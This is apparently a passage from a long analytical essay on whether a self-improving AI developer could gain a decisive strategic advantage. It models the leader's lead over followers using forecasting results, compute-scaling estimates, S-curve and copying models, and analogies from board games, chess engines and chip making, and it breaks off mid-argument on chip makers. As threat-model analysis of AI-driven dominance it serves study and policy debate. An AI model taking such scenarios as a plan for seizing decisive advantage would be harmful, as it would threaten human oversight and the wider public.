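AI forecasters have caught up with human experts very quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of its ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means equal performance:

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
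|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals did slightly better than the team result suggests, since four of the ten beat every AI system.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest open to anyone, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports this and a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found AI level with superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. Luck helps decide who comes first among hundreds of entrants, so the comparison between teams is better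 evidence of typical ability.

These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, because AI has matched trained people but not clearly passed them. The AI team's score should stay near zero if people are close to the ceiling, and become clearly positive over the next few seasons if they aren't. One more season of near-equality wouldn't be enough to show which is true.

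The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he reversed his view in August 2026. He argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that the models now reason through questions as a skilled forecaster would and still improve dramatically with more computation. He discloses that he works with an AI forecasting company.

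Differences between people suggest that skill can extend how far ahead someone can forecast. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Ordinary forecasters therefore had a lot of room to improve, though this doesn't show how much room the best have. In chaotic systems such as the weather, each further extension of the forecast becomes much harder.

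Adding more forecasters isn't an easy way past the limit either. Wilson also tested a team of all 274 AI systems, which scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. A leader with enough computing power to run millions of forecasters would still have to make them better.

Tournament questions also differ from strategic ones. Predicting whether a state will restrict data centres usually has no effect on the answer, but an enemy may change its move because a general predicted it. A reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, makes a similar point about persuasion and geopolitics, where people who realise that somebody is working against their goals study what is happening and adapt. Against such opponents, a forecasting advantage is relative, so a follower whose AI can anticipate what the leader expects could avoid doing it, even if that AI forecasts slightly worse in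 general.

### What three and six orders of magnitude might buy

Ryan Greenblatt expects that research ability can rise far above that of the best people. The millionfold gain that Forethought attributes to him is based on a calculation in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could provide three times as many copies of an AI, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and raise its skill by about 1.2 standard deviations, all at once. A standard deviation here measures how much people in a profession differ in skill. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median.

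He starts from the point where AI has fully automated a developer's research, with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed. Part of that speed comes from working without rest and coordinating better. The last column of the table below gives his rounded results, and the middle column gives the results for half the distance at the same rates.

| | At full automation | After 3 orders of magnitude | After 6 orders of magnitude |
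|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | about 540,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50× | about 100× | 200× |
| Equivalent number of workers | 1 million | about 53 million | 4 billion |
| Skill compared with the best human researcher | slightly below | about 3 standard deviations above | about 6 standard deviations above |

In his view, the AI workforce in the last column would vastly outcompete the whole world at cognitive work. It could also arrive quickly. His median estimate is six orders of magnitude of progress in the first year after full automation, while Forethought gives about a 60% chance of more than three, counting software progress alone.

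Forethought estimates that the software ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. The middle column is therefore at most halfway to the ceiling, and the last column would only just reach the lowest estimate. If a decisive capability took three orders of magnitude, it would lie well below the ceiling throughout Forethought's range. If it took eight, it would lie above the ceiling at the low end of the range and halfway to it at the high end.

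This comparison is very speculative because it combines two sets of guesses. Greenblatt calls his post more speculative and confusing than usual. His figure for skill comes mainly from exams and contests. For example, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Other comparisons gave him from one to six standard deviations per order of magnitude of effective compute. He also has to extend the trend far beyond human ability. Six standard deviations above the best researcher is about 11 above the median, and he thinks human variation probably ends at seven to nine.

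How one describes the result also depends on the comparison group. Six standard deviations is 1.2 times the gap between the median and the best member of a profession of two million, not the three times Forethought reports. It is twice the median-to-best gap within an AI company, where Greenblatt supposes even the median employee is well above the profession's median.

Greenblatt and Narayanan agree that extra ability may be worth little in some fields. Greenblatt suggests judging a field by how much more its best people achieve than its merely good ones. In AI research the gap is large, so he expects further gains beyond the best humans, though he accepts that the benefits could run out soon after the human range. By the same test, forecasting looks less promising, since the best AI systems and the professionals now score almost the same.

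A leader could therefore be close to the ceiling in forecasting but far below it in AI research. Its persuasive skill might hardly improve while the number of people it could talk to grew a thousandfold. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the capabilities they discuss, a self-improving leader could still become dominant through research.

### Weapons and factories

Research leads to domination only if its results are put to use in the physical world. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists biological weapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that rapid research could bring, but predicts uneven progress across fields. Mathematics and computer science could speed up most, because researchers can work by reasoning or simulation. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, would speed up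 less.

If faster AI shortens only the thinking, a project takes

total time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + physical time.

Suppose a new weapon needs two years of design and two years of construction and testing. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast finishes the design in about a week, but the project still takes about two years, and no further increase in speed could bring it below two. Better skill can also shorten construction and testing, for example by replacing tests with simulations or choosing a design that is easier to build. If it halved that time, the weapon would be ready in about a year.

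The time needed to build a decisive weapon delays the leader but doesn't necessarily help the follower catch up. If both need two years to build it and the follower starts six months later, the follower also finishes six months later. The follower gains ground if it has better factories, and a developer that leads in software may not have them. With enough of these factories, the follower could build the weapon in 18 months and finish at the same time as the leader. Construction also gives others time to notice and respond, since a large plant is harder to hide than a training run.

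A weapon has an absolute threshold if rivals can neither survive nor deter its use. Drones, by contrast, give only a relative advantage if better drones can shoot them down. Followers can also reach absolute thresholds of their own. A country whose nuclear weapons would survive any attack may be able to deter an opponent with ten times as many, so a leader's growing superiority in other weapons might not become decisive.

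Industrial output is mostly a relative advantage, and its limits are energy, materials and the time needed to build machines that build more machines. If capacity doubles at a steady rate for both developers, the leader's output compared with the follower's is

2^(time lag ÷ doubling time).

If the follower is six months behind and capacity doubles every year, the leader has only 1.4 times the follower's output. If capacity doubled every month, the leader would have 64 times as much. A short head start could therefore lead to dominance with rapidly self-reproducing factories, but not with ordinary ones.

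The leader would also start small compared with the rest of the world. In the discussion beneath KatjaGrace's guide, Christiano notes that a billion-dollar project whose productivity rose 1,000-fold would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A 1,000-fold increase in capacity takes ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year or ten months at one a month. Christiano thinks others would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's factories by force than the firm would be to seize theirs.

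Evidence on weapons and industry is less direct than evidence on persuasion or forecasting, because tests can show that a model designs well but the design still has to become a working product. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan describes a large gap between models and products and warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. A guide to their views in the newsletter of the same name applies this reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

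Greenblatt is less confident that those outside limits would hold. He estimates that AI systems six orders of magnitude beyond full automation would have about a 50% chance of achieving, within a year, technological progress as transformative as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom). Progress on that scale could shorten construction times, and the leader might then reach the thresholds for weapons and industry soon after the software advance. If construction still took years, the leader's software might reach its ceiling while the first new factories were still being built.

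## Calculating the lead on the way to the ceiling

How far ahead a self-improving leader gets depends on how far behind the follower starts, how distant the ceiling is, and how quickly a developer approaches it. The simplest calculation puts both developers on the same S-curve and measures the distance between them. Real developers also copy one another and wait for training runs to finish, and these complications can be added to the calculation one at a time.

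### Two developers on one curve

Suppose that capability rises from zero to a ceiling of D orders of magnitude of effective compute along a logistic curve, the standard S-curve:

leader's capability = D ÷ (1 + e^(−kt))

Here t is the time since the leader passed the middle of the climb, and k is the steepness. The follower moves along the same curve with a time lag of L. The gap is widest halfway between the moments when the two developers pass the middle, and its size is then

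widest gap = D × tanh(kL ÷ 4).

Tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, so the gap can't exceed D. Steepness is hard to picture, but it can be replaced by T, the time a developer takes to get from 10% to 90% of the climb. T equals 4.39 ÷ k, which turns the formula into

widest gap = D × (9^(L/T) − 1) ÷ (9^(L/T) + 1).

For a given ceiling, the widest gap therefore depends only on the ratio of the lag to the length of the climb. A six-month lag in a one-year climb produces the same gap as a one-year lag in a two-year climb.

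A lag of six months fits some current judgments of how far China trails America. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan puts China's best models "several months or more" behind American ones. In the scenario in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China is three to six months behind, even though America has five times the compute. *Why America Wins* argues that the important quantity is how much compute a single project controls. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. A country that pools its chips in one project can therefore narrow the gap between projects even if the gap in national compute stays the same.

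With a lag of six months and a ceiling of ten orders, close to the middle of Forethought's range for software, the results are:

| Climb from 10% to 90% | Widest gap (orders) | Months from the peak until the gap is below 1 order | Months with a gap of at least 3 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.0 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 1 year | 5.0 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| 2 years | 2.7 | 12.1 | 0 |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0 |

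In the one-year climb, the leader gets 100,000 times as much effective compute as the follower, but in the five-year climb it gets only about 12 times as much. At its fastest, effective compute grows by 11 orders of magnitude a year in the one-year climb and 2.2 in the five-year climb, compared with about one a year recently.

A fast climb opens a wide gap but also closes it quickly, because the follower makes the same climb six months later. In the one-year case, the leader's advantage shrinks from a factor of 100,000 to ten in under nine months.

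### What a ceiling cannot shorten

Whenever the leader crosses an absolute threshold, the follower crosses it L months later, so the leader is alone above it for exactly L months. This duration doesn't depend on the height of the ceiling or the speed of the climb. The result holds for any path, logistic or not, that both developers follow with a fixed lag, including one that never flattens.

The ceiling does change how far ahead the leader is when the follower arrives:

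| Threshold (orders) | Months the leader is alone above it | Leader's margin when the follower arrives, one-year climb | The same margin, five-year climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In the one-year climb, when the follower reaches a threshold at three orders of magnitude, the leader has almost 90,000 times its effective compute, compared with only about eight times for a threshold at nine orders. If the leader hasn't secured its position by then, a threshold near the ceiling leaves it much less able to resist a newcomer. But the follower doesn't arrive any sooner unless something else shortens the lag.

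The ceiling helps followers more when the threshold is relative. A leader that needs a margin of three orders of magnitude has it for about nine months in the one-year climb. It never reaches that margin in the five-year climb, because the gap stays below three orders if the climb takes longer than about 21 months. Nine months is also close to the longest the leader could keep the margin at any speed. With an almost instantaneous climb, the leader would keep it for only six months, since the follower would erase it as soon as its own climb began.

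A lower ceiling also narrows the gap in proportion. In the one-year climb, the gap barely reaches three orders of magnitude if the ceiling is six, and reaches eight if the ceiling is 16.

### Returns that fall on the way up

The logistic curve is convenient, but nothing about AI research implies that exact shape. Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion builds the climb from the returns to research instead. Each time software doubles, the simulation updates two numbers:

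next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

next r = current r − starting r ÷ number of doublings to the ceiling

The first line comes from the growth equation. The second lowers *r* by the same amount every time, so *r* reaches zero at the ceiling.

The calculation also needs a starting speed. Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months and that full automation speeds this up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Full automation here means replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers surveyed about such a change gave estimates that imply a tenfold speed-up of software progress, but when they estimated each source of the gain separately, the total was 28-fold. The growth equation gives a speed-up of about 15-fold. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems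 would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The simulation then runs many times, drawing its inputs at random from their ranges each time. In 57% of the runs, AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it makes at least ten. Forethought rounds these to 60% and 20%. A year of progress means overall progress at the recent pace. Half of that progress came from extra computing power, so three years of it equal six years of software progress. The fastest year of the one-year climb contains eight years of overall progress, and the fastest year of the five-year climb contains about two.

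Forethought simulates a single developer, but a second can be modelled as following the same path six months later. The table uses the median inputs: a speed-up of 8, an *r* of 1.2, a *p* of 0.3 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away. Software doubled four times a year and supplied half of each year's tenfold gain, so eight software doublings count as one order of magnitude.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader (orders gained) | Follower | Lead |
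|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

The lead peaks at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 300, so a leader that needed a margin of three orders would never have it. The lead drops below one order in month 18.

The leader also slows down early. Its progress is fastest when *r* falls to 1, only a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and after two years it has covered little more than half the distance. By the time it had gained eight orders, the next doubling would take almost 17 years. So on fixed hardware, the median path has a practical ceiling of six or seven orders, not 11. If a decisive capability required eight orders, the leader would not reach it through software alone in any period that matters, even though it is below the 11-order ceiling.

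This calculation assumes that *r* falls evenly, and Forethought says that assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sharply early on if further progress needed enormous experiments, or they might stay high until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. If *r* stayed at 1.2 for the first ten orders of magnitude, the leader would cover them in little more than ten months and would then be about eight orders ahead of the follower.

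A second reason to treat the median path with care is that it starts at full automation, although AI systems would speed up research before that. Forethought ran another version with a gradual build-up, a higher *r* and a more distant ceiling. In that version, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year rises from 18% to 32%, while the chance of fitting in three years barely changes.

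### How short a round of self-improvement can get

The growth equation leaves out the time an AI system needs to design, train and deploy a successor. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls this the generation time and argues that it controls how explosive self-improvement can be.

His argument starts from models in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody expects this, but such models can describe part of a real rise in capability. If every round takes the same time, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large those amounts are. Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if rounds shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shorten too slowly, because their total length grows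 without limit. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

Real rounds of self-improvement differ greatly in length. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a new way of printing chips takes decades. Ord thinks that the fastest rounds would soon stop producing gains if nothing else improved, and that every kind of round has some minimum length.

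He therefore sketches a climb in four phases. Progress begins at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, continues at a fast but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally flattens near a ceiling. In the steady phase the gap between leader and follower, measured in orders of magnitude, stops growing:

gap = (time lag ÷ generation time) × orders gained per round.

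Suppose each round brings half an order of magnitude. With one-month rounds, a six-month lag equals six rounds, or three orders of magnitude. With three-month rounds, it equals two rounds, or only one order. The lead would then stay level throughout the steady phase instead of peaking and immediately falling.

A minimum generation time matters most for the extreme results. If *r* starts at 2.4 in Forethought's recurrence, software at its fastest doubles about every five hours. Matching that pace with one-month rounds would take about 150 doublings per round, but the ceiling is only 88 doublings above the starting point. Forethought tested a version in which developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, and the results hardly changed. But that version lets training runs shrink without limit, which Ord considers unlikely.

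Slow rounds weaken the case for a runaway leader but don't eliminate it. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year. At that pace, a follower six months behind would trail by five orders of magnitude, the same as in the one-year climb. He also lists a wider gap between the leader and rivals a few months behind as one of the dangers of self-improvement.

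### A follower that copies

In every calculation so far the follower stays exactly six months behind. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, lets the lag change by giving the follower two ways to advance:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The second term is copying, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. The model is about international agreements to pause AI development, so it asks how long a leader could halt before the follower drew level. If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, the answer is

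catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × gap ÷ a.

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from copying with its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. Copying slows as the gap closes, because less is left to copy, so the follower covers the last stretch mostly through its own research. If a follower had kept pace six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, the formula implies that copying supplied about 80% of its earlier progress. It closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six.

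Gan's full model adds growing computing power and AI systems that speed up research as they improve. Its results depend strongly on the follower's resources:

| Follower six months behind | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| Little compute, no copying | 20 |
| Little compute, copying 10.6% of the gap each month | 12 |
| Half the leader's compute, no copying | 6 |
| The leader's compute, no copying | 4.4 |

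In the first two rows, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. In the last row, the follower needs less than six months to make up a six-month lag. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so the follower has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress.

A leader at a ceiling resembles a halted one because its capability no longer rises, so everything the follower gains narrows the gap. The model also shows why copying alone isn't enough. Against a leader that keeps moving at a steady speed, the gap settles at

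(leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) ÷ δ.

As long as the leader advances faster than the follower could through its own research, the follower never catches up, however easily it copies. A ceiling removes that obstacle by stopping the leader's progress. This is the best argument that a ceiling matters to followers.

The resemblance has limits. In Gan's model the follower's research becomes more productive as it advances, up to ten times as productive at the top milestone. Near a shared ceiling it would become less productive, so the final stretch would probably take longer than the model implies. A halted leader can also start again. In one of Gan's scenarios the leader waits for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still reaches the top milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front and its own research is slow.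 A leader that had only reached the limit of one method could recover similarly.

The times in the table follow from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the copying rate to fit them. Nobody has measured that rate. The nearest evidence is the leaderboard data, in which developers improved more where they were further behind. But Raman and colleagues found that this had more to do with a developer's own weakness in an area than with a rival's unusual strength there. That looks more like developers fixing easy problems than copying the leader.

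### When everybody speeds up

Shared progress can shorten a lead even if no one copies the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo discovered this through a mistake in his own 2019 argument that a decisive strategic advantage is possible without a sudden takeoff. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates the argument and then withdraws part of it. ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage.)

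The argument assumes that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but run 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thinks that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered the world. At AI's faster pace, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and he saw a reasonable chance that an AI project could keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

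His mistake in the last step was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains ten ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. Then AI raises the pace to 100 ideas a year, 90 of which are public. The leader still has its 30 private ideas, but the rival now gains that many in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 private ideas, but it finds only ten a year.

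Kokotajlo compares the developers to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road. If one enters three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind, as in the two-curve calculation with its fixed lag. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

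He still believes that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough and that such leads are common, but he no longer claims that a leader could easily keep one. This correction applies less to a self-improving leader that makes most of its own progress and shares little of it. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage.

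One reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo accepted that it might. The answer depends on whether the threshold for a decisive advantage is absolute or relative. Shared progress shortens the leader's time alone above an absolute threshold, because that time equals the lag. It has much less effect with a relative threshold, because the leader in the example is still 30 ideas ahead after the pace has risen.

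Another reader suggested that leaks and spying, which depend on people, would not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of shared progress. In Gan's equation, δ would stay the same while both developers' research got faster. If their research became ten times as fast, the gap would settle at ten times its former size.

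### The inputs that matter most

We can see which estimates deserve the most effort by changing one input at a time in Forethought's recurrence, with the follower on the same path as the leader. The widest lead is 2.5 orders of magnitude when all inputs are at their medians.

| Input | Median | Range tried | Widest lead (orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research, r | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.4 | 1.1 to 10 |
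| Speed-up from full automation | 8 | 2 to 32 | 0.7 to 5.9 |
| Time lag | 6 months | 3 to 12 months | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 11 orders | 6 to 16 orders | 2.2 to 2.9 |

The distance to the ceiling has the smallest effect, although the catch-up argument relies heavily on it. On the median path, the leader slows long before it nears the ceiling, so moving the ceiling further away changes little. Varying the distance alone somewhat understates its influence, because a nearer ceiling also implies a lower starting *r*. If *r* starts at 0.85 when the ceiling is six orders of magnitude away and at 1.4 when it is 16 away, in line with Forethought's adjustment, the widest lead ranges from about 1.5 to 5.5 orders of magnitude. A nearby ceiling helps followers mostly by weakening the leader's early acceleration, and much less by stopping the leader at the end.

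The value of 10 for the highest *r* is probably too large, since it requires doublings every five hours, which a minimum generation time would rule out. Even so, *r* and the initial speed-up determine whether the lead is hardly noticeable to a follower or several orders of magnitude.

The time the leader spends alone above an absolute threshold depends on the follower's lag. In Gan's model, halving the copying rate lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Giving the follower the same amount of compute as the leader changes the catch-up time far more, even if the follower copies nothing. For this kind of threshold, the follower's compute therefore matters more than the height of the ceiling.

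It is uncertain how fast the climb will be. Gan cites several forecasts of the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months, but there is a 10% chance of it taking more than 3.6 years in the fastest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the slowest. This period isn't the same as the climb from 10% to 90% of the way to a ceiling. If the two take roughly as long, though, the medians are below the 21-month cut-off, where a leader would get a margin of three orders, and the slowest 10% of outcomes are well above it.

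## Testing the calculation on technologies that neared a limit

In the calculations above, the gap closes because the follower keeps improving after the leader slows. We can check whether real followers did the same in board games, computer chips and solar cells. Board games have a fixed ceiling because nobody can do better than perfect play. Chip makers faced steeply rising costs without reaching a physical limit, and solar researchers came close to one limit and then found a way around it.

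### Games with a known ceiling

Hex is a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Computers can play it perfectly on small boards, so researchers can measure exactly how far a program falls short of the ceiling. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks learned by playing against themselves, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does.

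Playing strength rose by about 500 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, for every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a program with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of the games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. The rise stopped when the best networks matched a program that plays perfectly.

Suppose the leader always has ten times the follower's compute, and both double their compute every six months. The follower then reaches every level of play, including perfect play, 20 months after the leader. At this slope, the leader is 500 points ahead and wins about 95% of the games while both are still improving. Once the leader reaches perfect play, the gap falls steadily to zero over the next 20 months as the follower increases its compute tenfold.

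A larger board raises the ceiling. According to Jones, adding one row and one column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If the follower has just enough compute for perfect play on a 7×7 board, the two developers are level there. Perfect play on a 9×9 board takes 49 times as much. Neither developer has that much, so the leader is 500 points ahead again.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, two line-making games. Strength rose by about 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the slope in Hex, and kept rising at that rate almost until perfect play. In Connect Four, the trend between strength and network size broke down only for networks within about 10 points of a perfect player. A perfect player would score just 51.4% against a network 10 points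 weaker.

A developer watching these ratings would therefore have had almost no warning of the ceiling. On the logistic curve used to calculate the lead, progress starts to slow halfway up. In these games it continued at full speed and then stopped, so steady progress is weak evidence that a ceiling is far away. Neumann and Gros also found that a network's loss on positions labelled by a perfect solver was a poor guide to its playing strength, so a gap in loss may be of little use in predicting who would win.

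### Chess and the choice of opponent

Nobody has solved chess, but perfect play probably leads to a draw. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had AlphaZero play itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. White, who moves first, scored 51.8% in the fast games and 50.8% in the slow ones, and the share of draws rose with thinking time. These results don't prove that perfect play leads to a draw, because a program playing itself can't exploit mistakes it doesn't recognise.

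Correspondence chess gives similar evidence from competition. Its players have days for each move and may consult chess programs. *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a forum post about the world championship final of 2020 to 2022, counts 119 draws in 136 games. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without his games, 116 of 120 were drawn. The champion needed only two wins and a tie-break to take the title.

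Players expected even fewer wins in the next final. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Williamson, 2023), one participant counted 55 draws so far, and another expected a win only if somebody miscopied an engine's move. Williamson added that a player might withdraw. Winning margins used to be much larger. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses (*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*).

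Followers have caught up in this setting, because almost anyone with a good engine can draw against anyone else. Yet one engine still wins nearly every season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Its final, the superfinal, is a 100-game match between two engines. Since 2020 the usual finalists have been Stockfish, which long relied on rules written by people, and Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that copied AlphaZero's method.

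The results below come from *TCEC Season 17 Sufi* (2020) and three posts on the blog My TCEC Experience: *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023), *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) and *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). The last column shows each score converted into Elo points.

| Season | Date | Winner and score | Draws | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
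| 17 | April 2020 | Leela, 52.5–47.5 | 71 | 17 |
| 25 | November 2023 | Stockfish, 52–48 | 50 | 14 |
| 27 | January 2025 | Stockfish, 58.5–41.5 | 47 | 60 |
| 28 | September 2025 | Stockfish, 57.5–42.5 | 43 | 53 |

Stockfish's lead over its challengers did not shrink. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) lists Leela's losing scores in seasons 23 to 28, which range from 41.5 to 48 with no upward trend. In April 2026 Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41, a gap of 63 Elo points. This was Stockfish's 12th consecutive season title, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

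The falling number of draws doesn't mean that the engines play worse. TCEC's organisers choose the openings, and the engines play each one from both sides. If an opening leaves one side close to losing, a small difference in skill can decide the game, while the same difference might produce only draws from the normal starting position. So whether the followers have caught up depends partly on the starting position.

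However, more engines are now close to second place. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that three engines used to dominate the top division, but at least six would compete for a place in the next superfinal. Language-model leaderboards became similarly crowded.

Stockfish's code is public, so rivals can copy it without spying. They stay behind partly because it keeps improving. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) reports that Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Improvements are hard to find. The project tests more than 10,000 possible ones a year, so each point took roughly 250 tests. At 46 points per 14 months, a gap of 53 points would equal about 16 months of Stockfish's progress. That conversion is rough, because openings and thinking time affect how many points a given difference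 in skill produces.

None of this matters to an engine's human opponents. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. In the terms used for decisive capabilities, all the top engines long ago crossed the absolute threshold of beating every human, but Stockfish still has a relative advantage over other engines when the opening leaves it a chance to win.

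### How long AlphaZero's lead lasted

DeepMind announced in December 2017 that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish by 64 to 36, with 28 wins and no losses. That score implies a lead of 100 Elo points. chess24 describes complaints that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, for instance by giving it too little memory, so the true lead may have been smaller.

DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but did not release the program. The volunteers behind Leela, an open engine, generated its training games on their own computers. Leela won its first TCEC title in 2019 and its second in April 2020, both against newer versions of Stockfish than the one AlphaZero had faced. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) reports that some of the project's models are believed to be stronger than AlphaZero. Nobody could test this in a match without access to AlphaZero, but Leela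 had probably reached a similar level within about two and a half years of the method's publication.

Stockfish, the old leader, then copied a technique its challengers had made successful. It adopted a small neural network for judging positions in 2020, as *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* records. Combining the network with its own fast search kept Stockfish competitive, and it has won every season since.

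This is a favourable case for followers, since DeepMind explained how AlphaZero worked and did not try to stay ahead in chess. A self-improving AI leader might keep its methods secret and try to stay ahead. The case still shows that a follower can rebuild a system without its code or its trained network if it knows the method and can get enough computing power.

Leela also had room to improve through a better design. Monroe and colleagues replaced its older type of network with a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts its attention to how the pieces move. The new network was about the same size as the old one but made Leela more than 100 points stronger, over twice Stockfish's gain between versions 16 and 17. Using such networks, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of one TCEC knockout cup and won two other tournaments, but Stockfish kept the superfinal title.

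The new design also needed less computing power. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that an earlier version clearly outplayed AlphaZero with an eighth of the computation. A network of the new type also learned equally well from games played by the older type. A follower with a better design could therefore train on data from systems it was about to surpass.

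### Chip makers that stopped following

Chip manufacturing tests the premise that followers keep advancing. Chip makers name each generation of their manufacturing process by a length in nanometres, though the length is now only a label. More than 20 companies made chips at 130 nanometres, the leading generation in the early 2000s. In the mid-2010s, about five offered 14 or 16 nanometres: Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC. GlobalFoundries had licensed its version from Samsung, so it advanced partly by copying.

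In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process, and UMC also chose not to develop processes smaller than 14 nanometres. Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC continued developing the most advanced processes. The Chinese company SMIC later made 7-nanometre chips with older equipment, several years after TSMC.

Rising costs can thin a field even when every company knows how to take the next step. A chip maker has to pay for research and a new factory before it sells anything. If M is the money the whole market leaves over to cover those costs in one generation, and F is the cost for each company, the market can support at most

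number of companies = M ÷ F.

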